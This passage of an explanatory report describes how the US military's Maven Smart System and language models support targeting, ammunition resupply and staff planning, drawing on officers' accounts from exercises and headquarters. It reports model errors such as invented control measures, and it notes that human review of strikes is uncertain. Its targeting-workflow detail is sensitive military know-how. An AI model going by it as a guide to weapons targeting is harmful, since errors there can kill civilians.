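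| Around May 2026 | Roughly 80,000 | CSIS's inference from Palantir's claim that users double every six months |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | Mazol |

CSIS's figure is an extrapolation, but it agrees quite well with the others. Doubling every six months from 20,000 in May 2025 would give about 50,000 in January 2026, which is Mazol's number, and about 127,000 by late September. Growth may therefore have slowed a little since January, though "more than 100,000" could include 127,000.

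Mazol credits the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, for the latest increase. The war surely brought in users, but it did not obviously speed up growth. The number of users multiplied by about two and a half in the eight months before January and at least doubled in the eight months after. Emelia Probasco gives a simpler explanation in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), saying that Maven is growing "because people like it".

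None of these figures distinguishes an officer who works in Maven all day from one who logged in once for a class. Every combatant command held licences by early 2026, but a command can hold licences that few of its people use. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every command was also using the system by March.

### Orders from the Pentagon

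Until 2026, Maven had spread mainly because commanders asked for it. On 9 January that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, that increased pressure to adopt AI across the department. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that it authorized and tasked the Chief Digital and AI Office to make units' data available to AI systems. They had found that access to those data was the main obstacle.

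Hegseth's deputy, Steve Feinberg, followed on 9 March with a memo that ordered officials to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition program with its own line in the Pentagon's budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. The geospatial agency's part of Maven had gained that status in 2023, but the Smart System had not. Feinberg moved control of the system from that agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. He also called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of a plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services.

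Northern Command told DefenseScoop it expected no disruption from the change, and Transportation Command said it had no concerns. Most of the other commands declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon. A former senior defense official suspected that the hurried transition had left security flaws in the system.

In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco argued that Maven had succeeded because it had very little structure, and would not have grown so fast had it become a program of record earlier. But the services tend not to organise training and maintenance until a program has that status, so tens of thousands of people started using Maven before the services set up a standard course. Probasco blamed the delay for the lack of formal training and for Maven's shortage of computing power.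 Becoming a program of record should help, though she wondered whether it would also "squash the innovation" that had made Maven popular. The former official worried that if Maven became the platform on which all others run, the Pentagon would depend on Palantir for a decade.

For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a second system for managing battles. CSIS, which reports the request, does not say how much of it is for Maven, and the funding still depends on Congress's approval. Computing power also remains a problem. Mazol called it one of the department's biggest challenges, because the military cannot train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre.

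The Marine Corps went furthest in opening the system to its people. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October 2026 its units must provide Maven accounts to all authorised personnel, at every level and on every network they may use. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) says the licence includes the reserves. Each command must name someone to lead the work. The Marine Corps did not immediately answer Vincent's questions about what prompted the order or what it would cost.

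Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that people now also use Maven for routine staff work such as logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

### Chatbots arrived separately

Large language models entered Maven through Palantir, which announced a partnership with the AI developer Anthropic in November 2024 to bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Claude still powered Maven's language functions when CSIS described the system in 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out. By then SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had also agreed to supply technology for those networks.

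General chatbots reached staff officers by another route. Ask Sage, a commercial service, sells government offices access to language models from several companies. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where all its military and civilian personnel can use commercial chatbots. The first one it offered was Gemini, made by Google, seven years after the protests over drone video.

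A chatbot of this kind does less than a full decision support system, but it is much easier to adopt. The XVIII Airborne Corps needed years of exercises and a patient general to make Maven useful. A major who has to write a warning order can open a chatbot and paste in the notes, but may have no engineer nearby to tell when something goes wrong.

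## How does Maven Smart System support a decision?

Maven Smart System gathers the information for a targeting decision on one map, then sends the resulting order to the unit that will carry it out. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand from one system to the next.

Much about the system is secret. Public knowledge of it comes from demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir, from soldiers who have used it, and from unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS has read. Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, which divides Maven into modules, calls its account of the structure "somewhat speculative". Public sources document the order of the stages fairly well, but mostly don't explain how the software carries them out.

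### From data feeds to a shared map

Suppose the brigade that has to seize the bridge wants to destroy the enemy artillery behind the river. Before Maven, its analysts might have had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Army artillery staffs also lacked easy access to satellite images, according to Probasco. Maven combines these images with radar, intercepted signals and many other feeds. Central Command's version had 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that it now has significantly more.

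These sources use different formats, so the software has to translate their data into a common data model, a shared set of rules for recording vehicles, units and places. A drone might film a gun in a wood at noon, and ten minutes later an antenna might pick up a radio in the same wood. With a common model, the staff can see one gun reported by two sources instead of two unrelated reports in two programs. People decide which feeds to connect and who may see them. This control over access helped NATO members take part in Scarlet Dragon in 2023. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that several headquarters under three- and four-star officers now brief straight from Maven, without making slides.

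The software can match reports wrongly, merging two guns into one or counting a gun twice because it moved. Old data are harder to notice, since a symbol on a map looks the same whether the information behind it is an hour old or ten years old. A former barracks remains a barracks in the system until someone corrects the record. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes a deadly US strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab to faulty historical data of this kind.

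### From a detection to a strike

The main reason for using image recognition is the volume of images. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. A model therefore searches the images first and puts a yellow box around each object it recognises, and an analyst then looks at the boxes.

*XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a Field Artillery Association article by Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, describes how the corps tested detection models in 2023. The models searched ordinary satellite photographs and radar images for missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Analysts accepted or rejected each detection, and their verdicts helped improve the models. In June 2023 the corps deliberately strained its analysts by feeding thousands of detections from one area into the system.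 The Army Research Laboratory and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency collected the results. The article gives no rate of false or missed detections.

An analyst can reject the model's box around a farm trailer it mistook for a gun. But when the model overlooks a gun, it draws no box, and an analyst who has stopped searching whole images will probably overlook the gun too. The model's confidence estimate is of limited help. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such models can be wrong with high confidence, and that operators generally have no tool for judging when an error is more likely. A model trained on sharp pictures may also do badly if the only pictures available in combat are blurred.

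At the corps, detections appeared on the map for the whole staff, so intelligence analysts and artillery officers could work on the same detection. They then checked it against three documents that the commander had approved in advance: a list of the most valuable kinds of target, standards that a target must meet, and a table of how to attack each kind. The commander therefore makes part of the judgement before the first detection arrives. Goldfarb and Lindsay regarded this as the condition for letting machines do more. The documents may no longer fit the battle, however, if for example the list puts rocket launchers first but the enemy begins to ferry infantry across the river.

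Targets that pass go to the Target Workbench, the part of Maven where staff rank them by priority. The software then proposes and ranks ways to strike them. In Pentagon demonstrations, a user selects a target and compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The ranking can only reflect what the system has on record, so it may put the nearest battery first even when the brigade is saving that battery's shells for the assault, if nobody has entered that limit.

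After an officer chooses an option and gives the order, Maven passes the order to the Army's fire-control software or to the air force. In an exercise in January 2023, the corps sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. It sent another target through an air operations centre to a B-52 bomber, which dropped live bombs at the corps' base in North Carolina.

Approving a strike can involve many people besides the one using Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, a shorter version of the Forecast International analysis, draws on an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi. He lists planners who match weapons to targets and write the air tasking orders, intelligence officers who keep a no-strike list of places such as schools, and a lawyer who explains the consequences of each strike to the commander. Pentagon policy still requires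 people to select every target. Maven shortens some of these steps, and Chabrier-Montijo reports that the corps could take a sensitive target through its special review within two hours. Maven cannot ensure that anyone uses the time saved to check the target, and RUSI notes that the degree of human oversight during the war with Iran remains unclear.

After the strike, the user watches the target through drones or satellites, and analysts store their assessment of the damage in the same system. A destroyed decoy may look just like a destroyed gun from above. If an analyst records the decoy as a gun, the next planner will believe the brigade faces one gun fewer than it does.

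### What language models add

Maven could combine data and assess damage before it had a language model. Defense One therefore describes Claude, the model inside Maven, as an add-on that makes the system easier to operate. Without Claude, officers would have to do more steps by hand.

The simplest addition lets officers ask questions in plain language. An officer could ask which guns near the river have moved since yesterday, rather than setting filters for place, time and type of object. According to the documents CSIS read, one tool, Maven Threads, lets users analyse documents they upload. A second, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants that can draw on the organisation's own information. An officer could use either to summarise a long intelligence report. A third tool lets people without programming skills build and test small functions that use a language model.

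Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that a language model can also process thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. It might find, for example, that trucks visit the same wood every third night, which an analyst who sees the detections one at a time could easily miss. But the model may also suggest a pattern that is only coincidence, so someone has to check it against the images.

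Maven also helps American officers share targets with allies, a less dramatic use but probably a valuable one. Before sharing a target, officers must check what the rules allow them to disclose, which is notoriously slow. Maven's portal tracks the policies, processes requests and sends approved products to partners, and a language model helps users search a library of the rules. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco prefer narrow tasks like these, such as producing a version of a document for a partner country, because such tasks leave a model less room to invent things. An error could still expose an intelligence source.

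Sources differ on how far language models go beyond this. Defense One says Claude does not directly recommend targets. Batir said language models help analysts interpret the enemy's intent and develop courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield and received proposed courses of action, but the scenario was fictional and the features were still only planned. In March 2026 the company showed assistants that took in drone detections and recommended next steps. If a drone detects enemy guns, a recommended next step may well amount to a recommended target. Palantir evidently offers such functions, but the public does not know how often headquarters use them.

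### Is Maven fifty times faster?

The best-known figures for Maven's speed are that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. CSIS traces the second figure to an anonymous official at the geospatial agency, whom Manson quotes in her book. Both figures reflect the number of targets American forces handled per day, which rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with image recognition and then to 5,000 with language models, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's summary of a WIRED excerpt from the book.

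This is weak evidence for a fiftyfold gain. The geospatial agency was responsible for Maven's image recognition models, so its officials were describing the success of their own programme. The public versions do not name the headquarters, the period or the method of counting. They also differ on what increased. CSIS describes a gain in speed, while Hvylya describes the number of targets that forces hit in a day, which also depends on having enough aircraft, bombs and crews to strike the targets a headquarters approves.

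The war with Iran offers a rough comparison. Harper reports that, according to Stanley, Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. More than 1,000 of them were struck in the first 24 hours. The average does not support the figure of 5,000 targets a day, but it does not disprove it either, since commanders may not have wanted to strike that many. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI. Until someone publishes a measured comparison, the two multipliers are best treated as officials' estimates of what the system could do.

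### Three trucks and three gun units

Faster targeting also creates a supply problem, because guns that receive more targets use up their shells sooner. For this reason, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose ammunition resupply as one of their two cases. They divide resupply into four steps and suggest how an extended version of Maven could help with each.

| Step | How staffs do it now | What the software could do |
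|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | Estimate it from planned targets, the enemy and the pace of operations | Use the target lists that Maven already holds |
| Count the stocks | Collect unit reports, which are often incomplete or inaccurate | Update the counts in near real time |
| Write the order | Check the reports and ask around for supplies | Keep a draft order ready for a commander to review |
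| Plan the deliveries | Agree trucks, routes and times with everyone involved | Assign the trucks, using a live map of roads and threats |

The complete system does not exist, although the Army is working on better stock reports and on route maps. An algorithm can most clearly outperform a tired officer at planning the deliveries. Suppose three trucks must supply three artillery units, one truck to each, and the trips take the following numbers of minutes.

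| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truck A** | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| **Truck B** | 11 | 25 | 28 |
| **Truck C** | 20 | 22 | 24 |

An officer in a hurry might keep choosing the shortest remaining trip. Truck A goes to unit 1 in 10 minutes, then C goes to unit 2 in 22, and B is left with the 28-minute trip to unit 3, for a total of 60 minutes. An algorithm that evaluates all the trips together sends A to unit 2, B to unit 1 and C to unit 3, for a total of 12 + 11 + 24 = 47 minutes. The officer's mistake was sending A to unit 1, because B can get there almost as quickly but is much slower than A to unit 2.

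Three trucks can be allocated to three units in only six ways, few enough to work out by hand, but ten trucks can be allocated to ten units in more than 3.6 million ways. Standard algorithms find the best allocation without trying them all, and delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx solve much larger problems every day.

The 47-minute answer is correct only if every truck can make every trip and only driving time matters. Truck A may be unable to carry the rockets that unit 2 fires. If someone enters this limit, the best plan becomes A to unit 1, B to unit 2 and C to unit 3, which takes 59 minutes. Otherwise, the software will keep recommending the 47-minute plan, which would leave unit 2's rockets at the depot.

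The best plan also depends on how soon each unit needs shells. If unit 1 is under attack and will run out in ten minutes, only truck A can arrive in time, and the best plan again takes 59 minutes. If unit 3 has shells for only 20 minutes, no truck can reach it in time, but a program that only adds up driving times won't show this. Such a program also leaves out enemy drones watching the road and a driver who has been awake for 30 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS does not deliver off-road or under attack.

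In one example of a missing constraint, a target requires four cruise missiles of a type that only specially qualified crews may use. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. This appears to meet the requirement, but if the pilots' qualifications are not in the system, the software cannot check whether they are allowed to fire the missile, and someone has to call the squadron to ask.

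### Why the air tasking cycle still takes 72 hours

Planning a day of air strikes involves the same kind of problem on a much larger scale. Planners must match hundreds of targets with weapons, aircraft and crews, and assign escorts, call signs and radio frequencies. To add a target after the list closes, they must take an aircraft from another mission, which may change the refuelling plan for several others. Software could work through these changes quickly and offer the planner a few options.

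Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that software could speed up steps that now take 60 of the 72 hours. They expect allocation, which takes 12 to 18 hours, to need only a few hours including human review. Once planners have an allocation, software could write the air tasking order almost automatically. They would leave the choice of weapons and detailed mission planning to experienced people. These are forecasts. The figure for allocation draws on a 2005 dissertation, though the Air Force's current manual has the same timeline.

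All of this depends on the data, and planners have built most of the target list in Excel and PowerPoint. At almost every command that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consulted, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the main weapon system. Planners could in theory share one master copy of the list, but secrecy rules and poor connections often force each command to edit its own, and staffs then struggle to keep the copies consistent. Inconsistent copies can kill people, because if new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's spreadsheet may still send an aircraft to bomb it.

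Other data never reach the planners' files. Squadrons track pilots' qualifications, ground crews track which aircraft are fit to fly, and depots track their stock, but they often treat this information as local paperwork. When a ship reports that half of its missile launch cells are broken, planners need to know which missiles are in the working cells. Units hesitate to share such records because outsiders might misread them or find mistakes. Those worries are reasonable, but allocation programs can't use the records unless units share them.

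Twenty years ago, the Pentagon's main strategy review called for common data standards in fields ranging from intelligence to personnel. Since then, the military has become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units, but it has made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers and spare parts. The history of air planning software also suggests that writing programs is easier than connecting them to live data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco identified seven newer Air Force tools, and as far as they could tell, only one was connected to live data in working air operations centres.

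Their conclusion depends partly on the cases they chose. Companies solved allocation long ago, so it is not surprising that the main thing missing is data. Complete and tidy records would help much less with a task such as predicting what the enemy commander will do. But much staff work resembles the truck problem, and Stanley described the same weakness in September 2026 at the conference Harper covered. He said the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI, but not good at connecting its supply and procurement data well enough to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days.

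## Which planning tasks do staff officers give to language models?

Staff officers mostly use language models for reading and writing. They have a model find the tasks in a long order, summarise reports, or put a finished plan into the format the Army requires. They differ more in whether they also use it to come up with the plan. Most of the evidence comes from officers describing their own work. Three of their accounts are detailed enough to compare step by step through the planning process: a brigade's exercise in Louisiana, a year of exercises at a Marine college, and a real campaign plan in Japan.

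### A brigade order in 23 hours

In April 2026 the 3rd brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fought the resident opposing force in an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the planning in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The staff wrote three complete operations orders, each in about 23 hours. The captains say most brigades take much longer in such an exercise.

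Under an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available planning time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. A brigade that takes 23 hours to plan and follows the rule needs 69 hours between receiving its order and starting the operation. The brigade in the bridge example has only 48 hours, so its staff would have to finish planning in 16.

When the division's order arrived at Fort Polk, the staff fed it into an AI tool that listed the brigade's stated and implied tasks, its constraints and its deadlines. Officers checked the list and sent the battalions a warning order within an hour. For mission analysis, a second tool read the documents and produced a structured draft, so the operations officer could start from that instead of a folder of marked-up notes. Officers still decided which tasks were essential, which assumptions were sound and how serious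 the risks were.

The captains think the most important use is turning a spoken plan into a written order. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer spent 20 minutes talking through a complicated defence, covering terrain, routes, objectives and alternatives. The intelligence and fire support officers added details, and a transcription tool recorded the discussion. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format. Planners usually explain a plan aloud before anyone writes it down, and part of the commander's intent often gets lost in the writing. Because the model was rearranging what the officers had already said, it probably had less room to invent details than if they had asked it for a plan.

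At Fort Polk, an AI tool also redrafted planning products when the plan changed. If the commander moves an attack by an hour, for example, the timeline, the synchronization matrix and the rehearsal material all need correcting. The executive officer also had a tool write awkward questions about the plan, such as what happens to the artillery fire if the main attack gets through the obstacles 30 minutes early. He took them to a staff meeting. This use is fairly safe because officers can ignore a bad question.

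*3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) is a transcript of a press briefing by the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell. Bell said that each staff section had built its own chatbot and supplied it with Army doctrine and the brigade's procedures and formats. Over ten days, the intelligence section's chatbot processed more than 25,000 spot reports, which are short notes on something seen in the field. That is about one report every 35 seconds, day and night, so officers are unlikely to have checked much of the chatbot's output against the originals.

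Bell said the brigade could issue a warning order in under half an hour, while his captains wrote "within one hour". They may have meant different orders. The staff spent some of the time it saved on war-gaming, which took a little over four hours on average. The battalions had their orders 72 hours before the defensive battle, whereas most brigades publish theirs at about the time Geronimo's scouts set out. This gave the battalions time to rehearse, build every planned obstacle and add more. The defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to break through with robots.

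### What the brigade kept for its officers

The brigade's plans officer developed courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without using language models. Bell also refused to let AI write his statement of intent, which he called his own responsibility.

Bell and his captains give different reasons for the decision about courses of action. Bell said that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space. The captains argued that deciding where to concentrate forces and how much risk to accept takes tactical imagination and a sense of what the commander will tolerate, and that the commander must answer for the result. A better model might overcome Bell's objection, but not the captains' concern about responsibility. Neither account describes a trial in which a model proposed courses of action and did badly. The Breaking Defense headline *Army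 Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence, especially since Bell did find AI useful for testing a course of action his officers had already developed.

The tools gave units the wrong designations and mixed up the order of phase lines, the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate an advance. They invented plausible names for control measures (phase lines and similar lines, points and areas) that did not exist in the division's order. They also got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. In the bridge example, if an order understated the march to the upstream crossing by 45 minutes, the artillery might stop firing before the first company reached the water.

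The captains write that section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to trust any output they had not checked. But the captains could list only the errors that someone had noticed, and they don't say how many there were or how long the checking took, so the net time saved is unknown. They advise brigades to name a person to check each type of document and to keep one authoritative version of everything before adopting any AI. They think a brigade that skips these precautions would do better without the tools.

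The rotation is good evidence that a well-prepared staff can use language models in most of the planning process and still produce orders that battalions can follow. It does not show that AI won the defensive battle, because the brigade also brought more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment, Geronimo never found its command posts, and nobody ran the same exercise with the same staff and no AI. The authors were also judging their own work, in a division that the Army had chosen as a lead unit for experiments, and Lajeunesse was the brigade's innovation officer. The tools ran on an unclassified network with a good connection, so the captains want staffs to practise planning without them.

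### Marine students used the tool where they knew least

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model tool in four of its five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year. In *Human-Machine Planning* (2025), Joseph Chapa, who taught at the college, and Sofia Cantu, who had just graduated from it, draw lessons from student surveys and the vendor's usage data.

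Students used the tool most in the early steps, especially mission analysis. Chapa and Cantu explain this by distinguishing divergent thinking, which produces many ideas, from convergent thinking, which sorts and narrows them. A list of twenty things the enemy might do helps a team check that it has missed nothing, but is less useful when the team has to settle on one plan.

The students who kept using the tool in later steps rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suggest that their persistence helped. But students who got poor answers may have stopped using the tool, which would raise the average rating even if nobody had become better at using it.

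Students were also more eager to use the tool outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he turned to it much more readily when he played a logistics or information planner in an exercise. He expected it to know the basics of an unfamiliar field better than the advanced parts of his own. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the tool often got answers they already knew.

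Using a model outside one's own field is reasonable but makes errors harder to catch. An artillery officer will probably notice if a model gives a gun an impossible range, but may accept a wrong figure for a battalion's daily fuel when filling in as a logistics planner. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs checked output in fields they knew. The Marine students relied on the tool most where they were least able to check its output, although they could still ask it for the basics and check those with a classmate from logistics.

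When students had a question, they usually asked one another and often didn't use the tool at all. Many had started out enthusiastic, but most had little experience with language models and grew frustrated as they struggled to get anything useful out of this one.

Chapa and Cantu attribute the low use to how planning teams are organised rather than to a failure of the tool. They recommend ready-made prompts, coaching from a few well-trained members, and checkpoints at which the team must compare its work with the model's. However, the students may have been right to ask a colleague who knew the answer instead of the model. Mandatory checkpoints would increase use, but only a comparison of the finished plans could show whether they improve planning.

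The usage data make this account stronger than one based on memory alone, but Chapa and Cantu do not report the number of students or how far usage fell between steps. They had no control group and did not measure success by the quality of the plans. The students also used weaker models than staffs have now, so an expert might find a current model less redundant.

### Why a balanced plan can hide a missing decision

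Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at the headquarters of US Forces Japan, and his colleagues used language models while preparing a long-term campaign plan (Denzel, 2026, *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*). The models summarised guidance, drafted text and produced new versions of the plan. On classified networks they mostly used Claude inside Maven, and they also tried several models through Ask Sage.

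Denzel agrees that this saved a lot of time, but he worries that language models are very good at writing plans that look complete. Such a plan has several goals of equal weight, a matching line of effort for each, and a long list of tasks. It offends nobody, and every part is easy to defend. But a campaign usually has more goals than its people and money can support, so someone has to decide which goals matter most.

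If a headquarters has 30 officers and three goals that each need 15, assigning ten officers to each goal means all three fail. Dropping one goal allows the other two to succeed. A language model can write either plan fluently, but more data will not determine which goal to drop, because that depends on what the commander values and is willing to risk.

Denzel acknowledges that staffs wrote balanced plans long before AI, but producing even one coherent plan used to take a lot of work, and planners had to spend time on the difficult parts. Now a staff can have a plan ready to brief before anyone has made the hard choice. Denzel says he has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay had expected human judgement to become more valuable as AI made prediction easier. Denzel argues that when plans take so little work, it can also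 be harder to notice that nobody has exercised that judgement.

### How failed framings helped

His solution is to ask for several plans and study where each one fails. US Forces Japan has to keep forces ready, manage the alliance with Japan, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. The planners used language models to produce different framings, each a complete description of the command's roles, missions and functions. Each framing was orderly but distorted something, usually by making one role subordinate to another. For example, a framing built around combat readiness might treat talks with the Japanese government as a supporting task.

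New framings took little effort to produce, so the planners could compare several. Each failed at a different point, and they concluded that the difficulty was in the mission itself. If they had spent weeks on a single framing, they might have blamed its flaws on their own drafting and kept polishing it. They recommended accepting three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions, rather than offering the commander the least bad framing. The commander agreed.

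The method is sensible, but failed framings are weaker evidence when they all come from similar models. Denzel himself warns that AI applies doctrine neatly even to problems that doctrine does not fit. If all the models did this, the failures may reflect the models as much as the mission. The planners also had to know their command well to see what each framing distorted, and a newcomer might have accepted the first one.

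The outcome also fits Denzel's argument a little awkwardly. He wants commanders to choose one dominant purpose and accept losses elsewhere, but his own commander declined to rank the three roles. Denzel replies that each role could now have its own priorities and that the command exists to integrate the roles, not to rank them. That may well be right for a headquarters that mostly coordinates others, but somebody still has to decide which role comes first when two need the same officers in the same week.

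Denzel's account shows that planners in a working headquarters used language models over a sustained period and thought the models helped them understand their mission. Readers cannot tell from it whether the planners would have missed the three roles without AI, or whether AI will improve the campaign. Denzel helped write the plan he is judging, and he does not publish the framings, so outsiders cannot check where the framings failed.

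### The three accounts step by step

Denzel's planning did not follow the Army's seven steps exactly, so the last column of this table places his account where it fits best.

| Step | Brigade at Fort Polk | Marine college | US Forces Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of the mission | A tool lists tasks and deadlines; officers check them | Not described separately | Models summarise guidance |
| Mission analysis | A tool writes a first draft; officers correct it | Heaviest use | Models produce competing framings of the command's roles |
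| Course of action development | Officers work by hand | Less use | Planners look for the point where each framing fails |
| War-gaming | A tool suggests awkward questions | Less use | Not described |
| Choice of a plan | The commander decides | Not described | The commander accepts three separate roles |
| Orders production | A tool turns speech into a draft order and updates it | Not described | Models draft and revise text |

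The accounts agree most closely that staff officers use language models for mission analysis. That step requires a lot of reading, and an omission does less damage if someone notices it before the commander chooses a plan.

The brigade and Denzel's team differed most on who came up with the options. The brigade didn't use models for this, while Denzel's team had them produce one framing after another. The brigade had to position companies on real terrain within a day, and a wrong distance could ruin the plan. Denzel's team, in Japan, was working on a definition of roles, which is mostly words, and expected to reject the drafts. A campaign plan with no real priorities could go unchallenged for months, though, whereas an error in a brigade order may become obvious within hours.

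None of the three accounts compares plans made with AI to plans made without it, though *Enhancing Mission Analysis* did compare two students using AI with a conventional staff. The writers' agreement that judgement belongs to the commander is also weak evidence about what models can do, because they had all learned that principle from American doctrine before using a chatbot.

### Summaries, awards and pay

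Most use of language models in the US military has little to do with planning a battle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had only 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when GenAI.mil opened, and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users of the website around the start of September, when the Pentagon announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok. Later that month, Graham (2026) published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

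Michael described the typical user as an average employee, not someone fighting a war at Central Command. People use it to write job descriptions. He also cited an annual report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. He did not mention any check on the quality of such reports. About 50,000 people had signed up for training, or one for every 30 users.

The most obvious use for a staff officer is probably writing up meetings. In *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025), Jerry Champion, an Army lieutenant colonel, imagines an officer in the sixth meeting of the day, shortly after six in the evening. The officer downloads the transcript, asks a model for a summary, a list of tasks and a slide, spot-checks them, and is ready to leave at 6.15. Champion recommends the same method to officers who have to be in two meetings at once. His article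 is advice from an enthusiast and contains no measurements. It also includes a prompt that asks for three courses of action for structuring a new headquarters, a task that, unlike the brigade's defence, does not depend on terrain.

In *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, Moore (2026) collects examples from a division staff in Texas. The personnel section used an AI tool to analyse thousands of pay records, found the three most common problems among junior soldiers, and wrote a one-page guide to fixing them. The logistics section estimates that AI drafts save about five days in preparing an operations order. The operations section uses AI to summarise commanders' meetings, but one of its officers called it irresponsible to assume that everything the software produces is accurate enough. The staff supplied these examples and estimates, and the division's public affairs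 office published them, so they probably leave out uses that failed. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* describes a narrower tool for doctrine writers, which searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a task that could once take days.

Personnel papers are more controversial. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, writes in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that leaders use language models for evaluations, awards and counselling statements. Burke thinks the models are good at cleaning up the language but expects some soldiers to prefer no feedback to feedback from a machine, even when it is correct. Using AI mainly for these papers also suggests to soldiers that they are a low priority. But the old system was not very personal either. Burke's first award for a change of post reached him two years late and was clearly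 another officer's with his name put in.

Soldiers also build their own tools, with mixed results. The Army withdrew one called VECTOR, which its makers had advertised as using historical promotion data to help users prepare for promotion boards. According to DefenseScoop, officials said the tool never had access to that data.

### A language model as the higher headquarters

Language models also help to run exercises, for which organisers invent a war and must keep its details consistent. If they change one event, they may have to correct orders, intelligence reports and characters' biographies across thousands of pages. SWCS, the Army's special warfare school, describes a model that acts as a deputy scenario manager and keeps the storylines consistent.

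The Army's Command and General Staff College used a model to play a corps headquarters. Thad Weist, an instructor there, describes the two-week exercise in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Sixty-one students acted as the staff of a division crossing a river, and they needed constant news from the corps above them. The cell playing the corps was one medical service officer with little experience of targeting. Weist's team gave the model Army doctrine, the corps order and the students' own plans, and it wrote daily updates on the enemy, the damage from strikes and the progress of neighbouring divisions. When the organisers decided that a neighbouring division was 12 hours behind, the model wrote two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the units.

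A model's tendency to invent things does less harm here than in a real headquarters, since the organisers want an invented enemy. But an unrealistic enemy could still teach students the wrong lessons. Weist warns that a model may produce plausible but false damage reports, and that students may accept them uncritically. By the third day the organisers were also feeding the model's summaries back into it, and it began to forecast the enemy's moves five days ahead. Weist presents this as an advantage, but reusing the summaries could also carry an early mistake into every later one.

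The model even wrote updates to the corps commander's intent, the one document that Bell would not give to AI at Fort Polk. The intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, averaged 20 with the model, and someone on the student staff had to read all of them.

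## How good are the plans that language models produce?

The officers at Fort Polk and in Japan could tell that language models saved them time, but not whether their plans got better. Several researchers and the US Air Force have tried to measure plan quality, but their results differ, mostly because the tests measured different things. In one test, 97% of a tool's plans were valid, while in another even the best models missed about two fifths of what experts wanted to see.

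### Why a plan is harder to grade than a proof

Nobody can check a plan to seize a bridge the way a computer checks a mathematical proof, by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. Whether a direct assault works depends on how the defenders react. The brigade can carry out only one plan, so it never learns how the alternatives would have gone. Even a bad plan may succeed because an enemy radio broke. Two good officers may also disagree about which plan is better because one of them would accept more deaths to save six hours.

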